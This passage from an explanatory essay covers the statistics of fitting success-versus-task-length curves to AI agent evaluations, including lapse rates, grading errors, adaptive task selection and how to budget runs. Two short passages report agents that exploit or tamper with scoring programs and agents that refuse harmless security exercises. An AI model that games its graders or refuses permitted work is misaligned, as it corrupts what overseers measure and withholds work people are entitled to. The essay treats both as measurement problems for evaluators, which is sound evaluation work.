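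Wichmann and Hill found that when λ could vary between 0 and 6%, the estimates of threshold and slope were "essentially unbiased" with 480 or more trials. Fixing λ at a small constant such as 2% worked only when the true lapse rate was within about one percentage point of that constant. In Wichmann's experiments, even a single observer's fitted lapse rate ranged from 0 to 5%, which is too wide a range for any one constant to cover.

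Wichmann and Hill based the 6% limit on experience, and thought that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement. They also warned that the fitted λ is a poor estimate of the observer's true lapse rate, because an experiment contains very few lapses. They accepted this because they wanted the threshold and slope and regarded λ as a nuisance. λ is more useful to somebody choosing tasks for an AI agent, and a fit that corrects the slope may still estimate λ badly.

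### Prins's reply, and why λ and slope trade off

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that fixing λ at zero biases the estimates. But the threshold and slope estimates were still biased when λ was free to vary within Wichmann and Hill's limits. Prins says in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the bias was greatest when an adaptive procedure chose the stimuli. Such procedures use earlier answers to pick the next stimulus, and many of them rarely present one that the observer is almost sure to get right.

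Without very easy stimuli, the data can't show whether the curve levels off at 100% or at 93%. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* demonstrates this with 3,000 simulated trials, 600 at each of five stimulus strengths. The simulated observer never lapses, but even the strongest stimulus is so faint that only 85% of the answers are correct. The best-fitting curve has a lapse rate of 6.6%, but curves with lapse rates of 0 and 10% fit about as well. The trials only slightly narrow the range of plausible lapse rates assumed at the start.

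The same happens with agents. The two curves below have different slopes and very different lapse rates, but an evaluator who tested only tasks of one to eight hours would need thousands of independent tasks to tell them apart.

| Task length | λ = 0, β = 1, midpoint 4 hours | λ = 10%, β = 1.25, midpoint 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.6% | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 79% |
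| 2 hours | 67% | 68% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 51% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 32% |

A higher λ lowers the ceiling, so the curve has to be steeper below it to pass through the same points. An error in λ therefore produces an error in the slope, and fitting λ without any data on easy tasks leaves both undetermined. A hundred one-minute tasks would distinguish the two curves here, since one predicts about ten failures and the other at most one.

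This makes Prins's objection more serious for frontier agents than for most laboratory observers. METR's suite contains short tasks, which give some information about the ceiling. But that information depends on the quality of the tasks, and only a modest number of the short ones resemble real agent work.

### Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks

Barry's March 2026 note for METR tests how much failures on easy tasks affect the estimated time horizons. Barry changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, then refitted the logistic curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved the results. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

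The slope increases from about 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1.0. Because the curve no longer has to fit failures on short tasks, it can fall more steeply and cross 50% sooner. Of the agents Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially shorter 50% horizon after the change. This is probably because its horizon is so close to the end of METR's suite that, as with the smaller suites above, few longer tasks limit how far a flat curve can extend to the right.

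The experiment doesn't measure Opus 4.6's lapse rate, because Barry's edit removed all failures on tasks under 15 minutes, and some of those tasks may be hard for AI agents despite being short. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that some of them are. The 9-hour figure therefore reflects the effect of all failures on short tasks, and correcting for lapses alone would probably change the horizon less.

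One of Barry's alternative models multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, which fixes λ at 0.5%. Barry based the number on human reliability research, which puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100, but says the choice "was not carefully considered". The effect on Opus 4.6 was small. Calculating from the note's table of noise corrections, this 99.5% ceiling lowers the 50% horizon to about 11 hours 15 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from 70 to about 77 minutes.

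A ceiling of 0.995 reduces the penalty for an easy failure but leaves most of it in place. Barry gives the example of a group of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model achieves 90%. If the group has 20 tasks, the total penalty for the two failures and eighteen successes is 13.8 units with no lapse rate, 10.3 with the 0.995 ceiling and 6.5 with a lapse rate of 10%. If an agent fails several percent of easy tasks, allowing for half a percent leaves most of their effect on the fitted slope. This may be why the ceiling did no better than the ordinary logistic when Barry tested the curves on held-out task families.

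None of the four models that Nguyen and Fithian fitted has a lapse rate. Three of them use a shared slope, which limits how much an agent's failures on easy tasks can flatten its curve, because every other agent's curve would have to flatten too. Their item-response model also allows an agent's runs on the same task to be correlated, which reduces the penalty for repeated failures. If the model predicts 99.9% success and the agent fails all eight runs, the penalty is 55 units when the runs are independent but about 16 when their correlation is 0.1. All four models still predict success rates approaching 100% on sufficiently easy tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent lapses.

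### Fixing, bounding, sharing or measuring λ

Fixing the lapse rate λ at zero is the worst choice if the suite contains many easy tasks. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues advise against it in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (2016), even though an ideal observer would have a λ of zero. A small constant such as 0.5% or 2% is better and adds no parameter to estimate from a small data set, but it works only over a narrow range. The evaluator should refit the curve with several constants, for example 0, 1%, 2% and 5%, and report how far the slope and the 80% horizon move.

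Another option is to estimate λ from the data within fixed limits, as Wichmann and Hill did. This works if the suite includes tasks easy enough that success is near its ceiling. Otherwise, the estimate can fall almost anywhere between the limits, and the slope estimate changes with it. The limits are also harder to justify for agents, since 6% reflects experience with trained human observers. A new agent that misreads an output format could fail 15% of easy tasks, and if λ were capped at 6%, the fit would have to account for the other failures by changing the slope.

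A prior also constrains λ, but without a sharp cutoff, by giving each possible value a weight before the evaluator sees any data. Palamedes Toolbox recommends different priors for animals, young children and experienced observers, and warns that a vaguer prior worsens the trade-off between λ and slope. For agents, a reasonable prior could come from the results of earlier models, using the same tools, on an audited set of easy tasks. It would need updating when the tools change, because many failures on easy tasks may come from the way an agent submits its work.

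Another option is to estimate one lapse rate from several data sets. According to Palamedes Toolbox's *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function*, if an observer takes part in several conditions of an experiment, the Palamedes software by default fits a threshold and a slope to each condition but a single lapse rate λ to all of them. The justification is that a lapse doesn't depend on the stimulus. The closest equivalent for AI would be to share λ across one agent's results on different kinds of task, such as debugging and data analysis.

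Sharing λ across agents is harder to justify. There is no reason to expect GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 to misread instructions equally often, and if they don't, a shared λ will distort both slopes. A safer choice is a hierarchical model, which gives each agent its own λ but pulls the estimates toward the average, most strongly for agents with few easy runs. It is reasonable to assume that broken tasks add the same amount to every agent's failure rate, because all agents face the same ones.

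Measuring λ directly avoids most of these assumptions. Psychophysicists include "free trials", with stimuli so strong that any error is almost certainly a lapse. For agents, the equivalent is a set of tasks much shorter than the agent's horizon. If the agent fails 6 out of 200 independent tasks, λ is about 3%, and the fit no longer has to account for those failures by changing the slope. The easy tasks should use the same tools and submission process as the long ones. In METR's 66 single-step tasks, an agent has no chance to give up halfway or submit its work in the wrong place. Even a perfect score on them would be compatible with a lapse rate of up to about 4%.

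For an agent whose time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite, the most defensible procedure is to combine a shared slope with a λ measured on easy tasks, or to show results for a range of λ if nobody has measured it. Fitting λ freely without easy tasks to constrain it adds a parameter but little information. The choice of λ matters most at the success rates where people might delegate without checking, because λ limits the success rate on even the shortest tasks.

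### Which failures are lapses

A failure on the easiest task in a suite is not necessarily a lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study that uses flashes and beeps as stimuli, counts an error as a lapse only if it would remain however easy the stimulus became. It notes that errors on the easiest stimuli tested can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. Similarly, a ten-minute task that needs obscure knowledge may be easy for the people METR timed and hard for an agent. A failure on such a task belongs in the main curve, as evidence that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

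Scoring errors are harder to separate, because mathematically they look exactly like lapses. Suppose a scorer rejects a share g of correct solutions and accepts a share f of incorrect ones, at every task length. If the agent's true success rate is p, the recorded rate is

(1 − g)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − g)p

This is the psychometric function again, with f as the guess rate and g as the lapse rate. A ceiling of 97% could come from a careless agent, a faulty scorer or both. Curve fitting can't distinguish these causes, so someone has to read the runs.

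*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures by agents operating websites and desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The benchmarks' verdicts were wrong in 15.3% of the runs, with a 95% interval from 10% to 22%. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task but the scorer rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. For example, WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, scored an agent as failing after it had correctly listed five book recommendations. In one of the broken tasks, an agent had to read a battery's charge on a machine with no battery data.

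Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks database records, but found them in more than one in five failures on WebArena and on AssistantBench, whose tasks use the live web. METR's tasks are self-contained, so these rates may not apply to them, but they have had similar faults. When METR prepared TH1.1, it changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring functions had errors, or agents could easily exploit them.

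Benchmark errors that cause a small share of failures on hard tasks can cause most failures on easy ones, even if the error rate is the same. Suppose 1% of tasks at every length are graded in a way that rejects correct work. If the agent would otherwise succeed half the time, about 1% of its recorded failures are benchmark errors. If it would otherwise succeed 99.5% of the time, about two thirds are. An average such as Dong and colleagues' 15.3% is therefore a poor guide to failures on the easiest tasks, and an auditor with limited time should begin with those tasks.

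Repeated runs help to find the faults. An agent that lapses at random on 2% of runs has a 15% chance of failing at least one run in eight, but almost no chance of failing all eight. If it fails every run of a five-minute task, the cause is something that recurs, such as a missing file or an instruction that the agent always misreads. If strong agents from several developers all fail every run, the most likely cause is the task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a 0% pass rate over many trials as a warning of a broken task or scorer before concluding that the model is incapable.

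To decide such cases, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether a competent developer who had read only the prompt could reliably produce a passing solution. If not, the task is at fault, even if the agent also made mistakes. If the prompt was clear and the agent ignored or forgot a requirement, the error is the agent's. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) divides apparent errors into those of the model, the grader and the benchmark, and counts only the first kind against the model. Auditors can do part of this work before any agent attempts the tasks. BenchGuard, the auditing system in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), has a language model compare the parts of a task's definition with one another, along with the agent's program and the scoring log when they exist.

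An agent may refuse a harmless security exercise because it resembles an attack, even if the agent is able to do the exercise and the task has no faults. A company that wants the exercise done would count the refusal as a failure. But the refusal depends on the task's subject rather than its length, and it will probably recur on every run. An evaluator should report the refusal rate separately, because otherwise a suite with many short security tasks would make the agent's curve look flat for all kinds of work.

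Evaluators usually repeat or exclude runs in which the testing system crashed, on the assumption that the crash had nothing to do with the agent. METR's public data include a flag for runs that ended in a fatal error. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, excluded these runs from the main reanalysis of the data and included them in one version as a check. Excluding them is safe only if crashes are unrelated to what the agent does. If an agent fills the machine's memory and brings the system down, the evaluator should count the run as a failure.

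Limits on time or on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, need more care because they affect long tasks most. Zhao asked an open model from OpenAI to do calculations of 48 or 96 steps. At 96 steps, 69 of 800 runs gave no readable answer, 21 of them because the model had used up its tokens. No other condition had more than 17 such runs. Failures that become more common with length are part of the slope. Treating them as a constant lapse rate would set the ceiling too low for short tasks, where such failures are rare, and make the rest of the curve look too steep. A limit that nobody would impose in real use should be raised before the measurements, because it is impossible to know afterwards which of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

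Zhao also shows how to handle cases that remain doubtful. Zhao counted unreadable answers as failures, as planned in advance, and found that accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the 96-step task than in the 48-step one. Rescoring all 69 unreadable answers as correct still left a difference of at least 22.8 points. An evaluator can treat ambiguous failures on easy tasks the same way, by fitting the curve once with all of them as failures and once with all as successes. If the two slopes are close, the evaluator doesn't need to settle each case.

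### Successes that the agent did not earn

Unexpected successes on very long tasks can also flatten the curve. If the curve predicts a 0.1% chance of success and the scorer records a pass, the penalty is again 6.9 units, and a flatter curve would reduce it. If 100 tasks of 64 hours are added to the steep agent's original results, from before the three failures, the agent should complete about three of them. If the scorer wrongly passes five more, the fitted slope falls from 1.22 to 1.11 and the 50% horizon rises from four hours to about 4 hours 20 minutes.

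Such passes can come from tests that check too little, answers the agent finds online, or an agent tampering with the scoring program. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* lists both overly broad and overly narrow tests. Narrow tests lower the ceiling by rejecting good solutions, and broad tests raise the floor by accepting bad ones. METR's reviewers look for runs that exploited the scorer and correct them, but an exploit they miss on a very long task has a large effect because few agents have any real successes on such tasks.

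A guess rate γ in the fitted curve would account for false successes as λ accounts for lapses. It has the same weakness, since an evaluator can estimate it only from tasks that are far too hard for the agent. Impossible tasks would provide a direct check, because any pass on a task with no valid solution is a false success. Someone who knows the subject could also check a random sample of recorded passes on the longest tasks.

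Evaluators have more reason to investigate surprising failures than surprising successes, and audits tend to focus on failures. Dong and colleagues examined only runs that the benchmarks had recorded as failures, and they acknowledge that their audit can't estimate how many recorded successes were false. If an evaluator corrects only false failures, every correction raises the agent's score. Evaluators who audit easy tasks should therefore audit hard ones too, using reviewers who don't know the recorded verdicts.

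## Planning which tasks to run and how often

The choice of task lengths matters as much as the number of runs, and the best lengths for measuring the threshold, the slope and the lapse rate are all different. For example, a hundred runs on tasks at exactly an agent's 50% horizon would locate the horizon well but provide almost no information about the slope, because steep and shallow curves with the same horizon both predict 50% success there.

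### Where the information lies

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how informative an observation is about a parameter. A run is informative if a small change in the parameter would change the probability of success by a lot compared with the random variation between runs. The standard error of an estimate is at best one over the square root of the total information, so four times the information halves this minimum.

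Write L for the log odds of success, so that L = β ln(h/t). A small change in L changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and the variance of a single run is also p(1 − p). Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives p(1 − p) as the information about L. Raising ln h by one unit raises L by β, and raising β by one unit raises L by ln(h/t), which equals L/β. One run therefore provides

information about ln h = β² p(1 − p)

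information about β = (L/β)² p(1 − p)

A run gives the most information about the horizon when the success rate p is 50%. It gives none about the slope there, because L, the log-odds of success, is zero. Information about the slope is proportional to L²p(1 − p). Further from the horizon, L² grows while p(1 − p) shrinks, and their product peaks where L(2p − 1) = 2. This happens at L = ±2.40, or success rates of about 92% and 8%. An evaluator who wants to estimate both parameters can instead use a D-optimal design, which minimises the area of their joint confidence region. The best success rates are then about 82% and 18%, where L(2p − 1) = 1.

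The table shows how much information a run provides at various success rates, as a share of the maximum. It assumes that the evaluator divides the runs equally between tasks shorter than the horizon and tasks longer than it.

| Success rate | About the horizon | About the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% or 40% | 96% | 9% |
| 70% or 30% | 84% | 34% |
| 82% or 18% | 59% | 77% |
| 92% or 8% | 29% | 100% |
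| 97% or 3% | 12% | 80% |
| 99% or 1% | 4% | 48% |

Tasks slightly too far from the horizon provide more information about the slope than tasks slightly too near it, but lapses reduce this advantage for very easy tasks. Even if the evaluator knows the lapse rate, a rate of 2% removes a fifth of the slope information from tasks the agent would otherwise complete 92% of the time, and two thirds from tasks it would otherwise complete 99% of the time.

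With N independent tasks, half at each of the best two lengths, the total information about β is 0.439 N/β². This gives the best possible relative error:

SE(β)/β ≈ 1.5/√N

At best, 100 tasks give a standard error of 15% on the slope β. Reducing it to 10% takes 228 tasks, the size of METR's TH1.1 suite, and reducing it to 5% takes more than 900. For the horizon h, the best case with N tasks is SE(ln h) = 2/(β√N), so the horizon is harder to locate when the curve is shallow. With 228 tasks, all as long as the horizon, the 95% interval extends a factor of 1.24 either way if β = 1.2 and a factor of 1.54 if β = 0.6.

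Evaluators won't quite achieve these figures, because placing the tasks perfectly requires knowing h and β beforehand. With only two task lengths, they also can't check whether the curve between them is logistic. Spreading the tasks over a band around each ideal length loses a little precision but allows some check on the curve's shape.

Measuring the lapse rate requires far easier tasks, short enough that ordinary failures are rare compared with lapses. Suppose the lapse rate is 2% and the evaluator wants ordinary failures to be a tenth as common as lapses. For an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1.2, tasks that take a person about 80 seconds are short enough. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the tasks would have to take a person less than 1.5 seconds, and hardly any real work is that short. If the second agent's slope is really 0.95 and only looks like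 0.6 because of its lapses, one-minute tasks would be short enough. How well an evaluator can measure lapses therefore depends on the slope, which is uncertain until someone has measured the lapses.

### When the suite ends too soon

The agent with the 12-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 resembles Claude Opus 4.6 as METR's standard method describes it. It would succeed 92% of the time on 13-minute tasks, which are shorter than the horizon by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and 8% of the time on tasks longer than the horizon by the same factor. Those tasks would take about 650 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take 30 hours, and the agent would still succeed on 37% of tasks of that length. Its success rate would not fall to 18% until tasks took 157 hours.

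Easy tasks can't replace hard ones when estimating an agent's horizon. If an agent succeeds on 92% of 13-minute tasks, its horizon could be 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, or 2 hours 24 minutes with a slope of 1. Results on longer tasks are needed to tell which is correct.

When a suite has a maximum task length, the best design uses tasks of that length and of one much shorter length. The next table gives the shorter length for the same agent, along with the number of independent tasks needed for a 10% standard error in β.

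| Longest tasks available | Best length for the short tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 650 hours | 13 minutes | 228 |
| 30 hours | 7 minutes | about 360 |
| 8 hours | 3½ minutes | about 590 |
| 1 hour | 40 seconds | about 1,600 |

Ending the suite at 30 hours raises the number of tasks by only about 60%. But the design puts a third of them, some 120 tasks, at 30 hours, and TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The design also relies on shorter tasks as the maximum length falls, and on those a few lapses can change the estimated slope a great deal.

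The result is a slope for only the short side of the curve. The data don't show whether success keeps falling at the same rate beyond 30 hours; the logistic formula assumes that it does. This may not matter to someone deciding whether to delegate half-hour tasks, but claims about month-long projects depend entirely on that assumption. Even the short side is complicated on METR's tasks, because 7 and 13 minutes both fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. A slope fitted to tasks at 7 minutes and 30 hours would average a flat section and a steep one. Adding tasks of one to four hours would reveal the difference.

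### How adaptive procedures choose the next stimulus

Psychophysicists also need to know the curve before they can measure it efficiently. The oldest approach, the method of constant stimuli, does not address this problem. The experimenter chooses several stimulus levels in advance and presents each one a set number of times.

The simplest adaptive procedure is the staircase. In the "two-down, one-up" version, the experimenter makes the stimulus weaker after two correct answers in a row and stronger after one error. The level settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is p² = 0.5, so the success rate p is about 71%. An evaluator could similarly give an agent a longer task after two successes in a row and a shorter one after a failure. Staircases find thresholds with few runs, but those runs cluster around one success rate, and a run at 71% gives little more than a third of the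 maximum information about the slope. Even this overstates what the clustered runs show about the slope, because telling a change of slope from a change of threshold requires runs at two well-separated task lengths.

The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler introduced in 1999, aims at both parameters. It works as follows:

1. List many possible combinations of threshold and slope, and give each a prior probability.
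2. For every available stimulus, calculate the chance of a correct answer and work out how the probabilities of the combinations would change after a correct answer and after a wrong one.
3. Present the stimulus that is expected to leave the least uncertainty, measured by the entropy of those probabilities.
4. Update the probabilities with the actual answer and return to step 2.

The stimuli tend to jump between easy and hard levels, as the information formula implies. Watson's *QUEST+* generalised the approach to any number of parameters, including the lapse rate, and to stimuli that vary in several ways at once. For agents, tasks could vary in both length and kind of work, with one procedure choosing both for the next task.

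Lapses complicate the choice of tasks. Prins found that if the psi method assumes the wrong lapse rate (λ), its estimates are biased. Freeing λ in a later fit doesn't remove the bias and may worsen it, because the procedure never collected the data needed to estimate λ. If λ is made a full target instead, the procedure uses many trials on very easy stimuli to measure a quantity the experimenter doesn't care about.

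Prins's solution, the psi-marginal method, tracks uncertainty in all three parameters but chooses stimuli to reduce it only for threshold and slope. It presents a very easy stimulus only when knowing λ better would help estimate those two. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* lets the experimenter classify each of the four parameters as a target, a nuisance or a fixed value. When Prins made the slope a nuisance too, the simulated runs estimated the threshold more precisely and the slope less precisely.

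*A MATLAB toolbox for the efficient estimation of the psychometric function* (Shen, Dai and Richards, 2014) describes Shen and Richards's updated maximum-likelihood procedure. After each trial, the program re-estimates the whole curve and calculates four "sweet points", each the stimulus level that would most reduce the error in one of the parameters. One is for the threshold, two are for the slope (near the floor and the ceiling of the curve), and one is for the lapse rate, at the strongest stimulus available. A staircase rule then chooses the sweet point for the next trial, moving to the next harder one after two correct answers and to the next easier one after an error. In an experiment on hearing short gaps in a sound, this procedure, the psi method and an ordinary staircase all gave good estimates when the expected lapse rate was low, but this procedure did best when it was high.

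### What simulations found

Comparisons of these procedures rely mostly on simulated observers, because nobody knows a real observer's true curve. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018), in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, simulated six procedures on a test of how well people sense the angle of a joint, varying both threshold and slope. The psi method estimated the slope best. The method of constant stimuli estimated it worst, because it ran too many trials at levels where the answer was almost certain. One of the staircases did fairly well because its large steps made it swing widely around the threshold.

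All six overestimated the slope. The psi method would typically estimate a true slope of 0.5 per degree as about 0.7. These simulated observers never lapsed, so the bias came from having few trials. Lapses bias the slope downward instead. Rinderknecht and colleagues caution that the psi method may have had an unfair advantage, since it assumed a curve of the same form as the one that generated the answers.

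It is easier to show that a method finds the threshold efficiently. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues simulated sessions of 60 to 120 trials in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (2026). At 120 trials, the psi-marginal method was 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli and 1.6 times as precise as the original psi method. With 60 trials, it matched the precision of the original psi method with 120. The study didn't assess slope estimates, where the gains could differ.

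The same simulations show how large the errors can be when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Some observers do worse again when a stimulus gets very strong, for example when judging depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. When the fitted curve could only rise with stimulus strength, every method failed on such observers, with median threshold errors above 4,000%, and doubling the number of trials hardly helped. Including the decline in the model brought the errors below 5%. The standard model of an agent's success is unlikely to be so badly wrong, but the flat stretch in METR's data is a milder example of a shape it doesn't include. An adaptive procedure that assumed a logistic curve would select tasks as if the flat stretch weren't there, and might never collect enough data to reveal it.

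### Adaptive tests for language models

Educational testers have long used the same idea, which they call computerised adaptive testing, and since 2025 several groups have applied it to language models. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for medical questions. The program asks a random first question, then repeatedly estimates the model's ability and asks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, until it has asked a preset number. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) instead stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit.

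The most informative questions change as a model improves. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) follows a simulated model through training on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the best questions are very easy at the start and very difficult by the end. Likewise, in any fixed set of tasks, those that once straddled an agent's horizon end up measuring its lapse rate a year or two later.

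Savings matter most for agents, because their runs cost much more than single answers. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), one of the most thorough comparisons cost about $40,000 for nine benchmarks, with only one run per configuration. The paper proposes keeping only the tasks solved in 30 to 70% of past attempts. Across eight benchmarks, this rule preserved the ranking of agents better than random or greedy selection.

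Choosing tasks with success rates between 30 and 70% is close to the worst rule for measuring slopes, because each run gives at most about a third of the maximum slope information. Standard adaptive tests have the same limitation, since they choose questions with a 50% chance of success. They do estimate a slope-like parameter called discrimination, but it usually describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, not how sharply an agent's success falls as tasks get longer.

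Selecting tasks by difficulty also distorts the success curve, which is an average over all tasks of a given length. The ten-minute tasks that a 30–70% filter removes are mostly ones that nearly every agent solves, and the twenty-hour tasks it removes are mostly ones that no agent solves. The filter therefore lowers measured success on short tasks and raises it on long ones, which flattens the curve. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which tests one agent repeatedly as its developers change it, warns that the pass rate on questions chosen for their information may not resemble the pass rate on the whole benchmark. A model of each question's difficulty can correct for this, but it requires results from many earlier systems and assumes that the same questions are hard for the new one.

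An evaluator can avoid the difficulty by choosing the lengths deliberately and then drawing tasks at random within each length. This loses little efficiency. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple random sampling was still a strong baseline, particularly for systems not used to design the test. Predicted difficulty is more useful to a developer looking for faults. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), using a language model's judgement of which tasks looked hard revealed failures early.

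### What changes when the subject is an agent

Tasks for AI agents are much scarcer than the stimuli in a vision experiment, where a researcher can show a pattern at any contrast, as often as needed, in a few seconds per trial. Someone has to write each task, test its scoring and pay people to do it. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task, so timing one eight-hour task can take 32 hours of skilled work. An adaptive procedure may call for a 650-hour task that doesn't exist, or for a fortieth 20-hour task from a suite that has ten.

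Observers answer one trial at a time, whereas an evaluator can start hundreds of runs at once. METR launches about 1,000 runs per agent. In theory these would take about a day, but restarts, task repairs and checks for cheating usually extend the work to a week or two. Choosing each task only after the previous run has finished would mean doing the runs one at a time, so 300 runs averaging an hour each would take almost two weeks. Two or three batches give most of the benefit of choosing tasks based on earlier results, since the first batch already shows roughly where the horizon is.

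A fixed subset of tasks can also be run entirely in parallel. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares fixed subsets with subsets tailored to each model. A fixed subset is ready immediately, but some of its questions will be uninformative for any particular model. That is probably acceptable for agents with similar horizons.

Money limits the number of agent runs, whereas fatigue limits the length of psychophysics sessions with people. Long tasks usually cost more to run, so the best design includes a smaller share of them than it would if all runs cost the same. For a given pair of lengths, the number of tasks at each should be proportional to 1/√(c p(1 − p)), where c is the cost of a run. In the 30-hour design above, a third of the tasks were long, but the best share falls to about a tenth if a 30-hour task costs twenty times as much to run as a seven-minute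 one.

### New tasks against repeated runs

In the formula 1.5/√N, N counts independent observations. Running an agent again on the same task is much easier than finding another task, but the repeated run is not independent of the first, because an agent that has just solved a task will probably solve it again.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation, which also arises when they interview several people in the same household. If each task has m runs, and two runs on one task have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by the design effect:

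design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. If ρ is 0, every run counts as an independent run, and if ρ is 1, all the runs on a task together count as one.

METR reports that GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solves another third and sometimes solves the rest, which allows a rough estimate of ρ. Six independent runs at even odds would all agree only about 3% of the time, so these runs were far from independent. Suppose the success probabilities are 1 for the tasks always solved, 0 for those never solved and one half for the rest. The variance between tasks is then 1/6 and the variance of a single run is 1/4, so ρ, the ratio of the two, is two thirds. The true value could be somewhat lower, because a task that is always or never solved in a handful of runs may not have a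 success probability of exactly 1 or 0. It could be higher if success probabilities vary widely within the mixed group.

With ρ at two thirds, a second run on a task adds only 0.2 of an independent observation. Six runs are equivalent to 1.38 independent observations, and infinitely many would be equivalent to 1.5, so METR's thousand runs would be equivalent to about 230 independent ones. The pattern extends well beyond GPT-5, since 83% of the run sets that Nguyen and Fithian analysed were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The correlation parameter in their item-response model differs from the ρ used here because it measures only the agreement that remains after the model accounts for each task's difficulty.

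Related tasks also provide overlapping information. If the tasks within each of TH1.1's 79 families were unrelated, perfect placement would give a standard error of 10% for the slope. If tasks in the same family always had the same outcome, there would be only 79 independent observations and the error would be 17%. The actual error is between these two values, and a new task from a new family adds more information than another variation on an old one.

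Whether to repeat runs at all depends on what a new task costs. If preparing a task costs C and each run costs c, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

m = √( (C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

For tasks that already exist, C is close to zero, and the evaluator should run every suitable task once before running any twice. If ρ is two thirds, two runs per task are about right when a new task costs ten times as much as a run, and METR's six are best when it costs about 70 times as much, which is plausible for long tasks with human timings. Repeated runs also help find broken tasks and provide evidence about how an agent fails, but neither use requires repeating the whole suite.

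### A plan for 350 runs

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 350 runs and has a large library of tasks up to 30 hours long. Results from similar agents suggest a horizon of about 12 hours, a slope between 0.6 and 1, and a lapse rate of around 2%. The task length at which the agent succeeds 92% of the time could then be from 13 minutes to just over an hour.

The first batch has 60 tasks, each run once, with lengths spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours. Using a slope taken from earlier agents, the evaluator can estimate the horizon from this batch to within a factor of about three. METR tunes the software around each new model on a separate development set of tasks. The evaluator should do the same and leave those tasks out of the fit.

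If the first batch confirms the expected horizon, the second adds about 240 runs, again on new tasks, to bring the totals close to those in the table. The success rates include the 2% lapse rate.

| Task length | Tasks | Success if β = 0.6 | Success if β = 1 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 minute | 100 | 96% | 98% | lapse rate |
| about 15 minutes | 60 | 89% | 96% | slope |
| about 45 minutes | 50 | 82% | 92% | slope |
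| about 8 hours | 30 | 55% | 59% | horizon |
| about 24 hours | 60 | 39% | 33% | horizon and slope |

If the first batch gives a horizon of four hours instead, the evaluator should use tasks about a third as long in every group except the one-minute group. The evaluator draws the tasks in each group at random from as many families as possible, and has someone check the instructions and scoring of the one-minute tasks before the runs begin.

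The information formulas, extended to include an unknown lapse rate, give a standard error for the slope of a little over 20% under this plan, whether β is 0.6 or 1. Knowing the lapse rate exactly would reduce this to between 15 and 18%. The 95% interval for the horizon extends by a factor of about 2 either way if β = 0.6 and 1.5 if β = 1. The lapse rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points if β = 0.6 and 1.5 if β = 1, so even a hundred one-minute tasks measure it poorly. These figures assume unrelated tasks and exactly known task lengths. Dividing the same 300 runs among 50 tasks, with six runs each, would roughly double the standard errors if ρ is two thirds throughout.

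The 60 tasks that take a day will be the hardest to find. An evaluator with only 30 of them could run each one twice, but those 60 runs would give only about as much information as 36 runs on different tasks. Money for writing new tasks should therefore go to day-long tasks first.

The last 50 runs are a reserve. Some will replace runs that crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. The rest can repeat one-minute tasks that the agent failed, to help show whether the task or the agent was at fault. The fit must exclude these repeats, because counting them would give the agent a second chance at tasks it failed without retesting its lucky successes.

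## Noisy task lengths and tasks of unequal difficulty

The precision figures for the 350-run plan are calculated as if every task length were exact. METR's timings and its expert estimates can both be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even if the times were exact, two tasks that each take people an hour could differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Timing errors and unequal difficulty flatten the measured curve in nearly the same way, but an evaluator should usually try to correct for only one of them.

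### How spread flattens a curve

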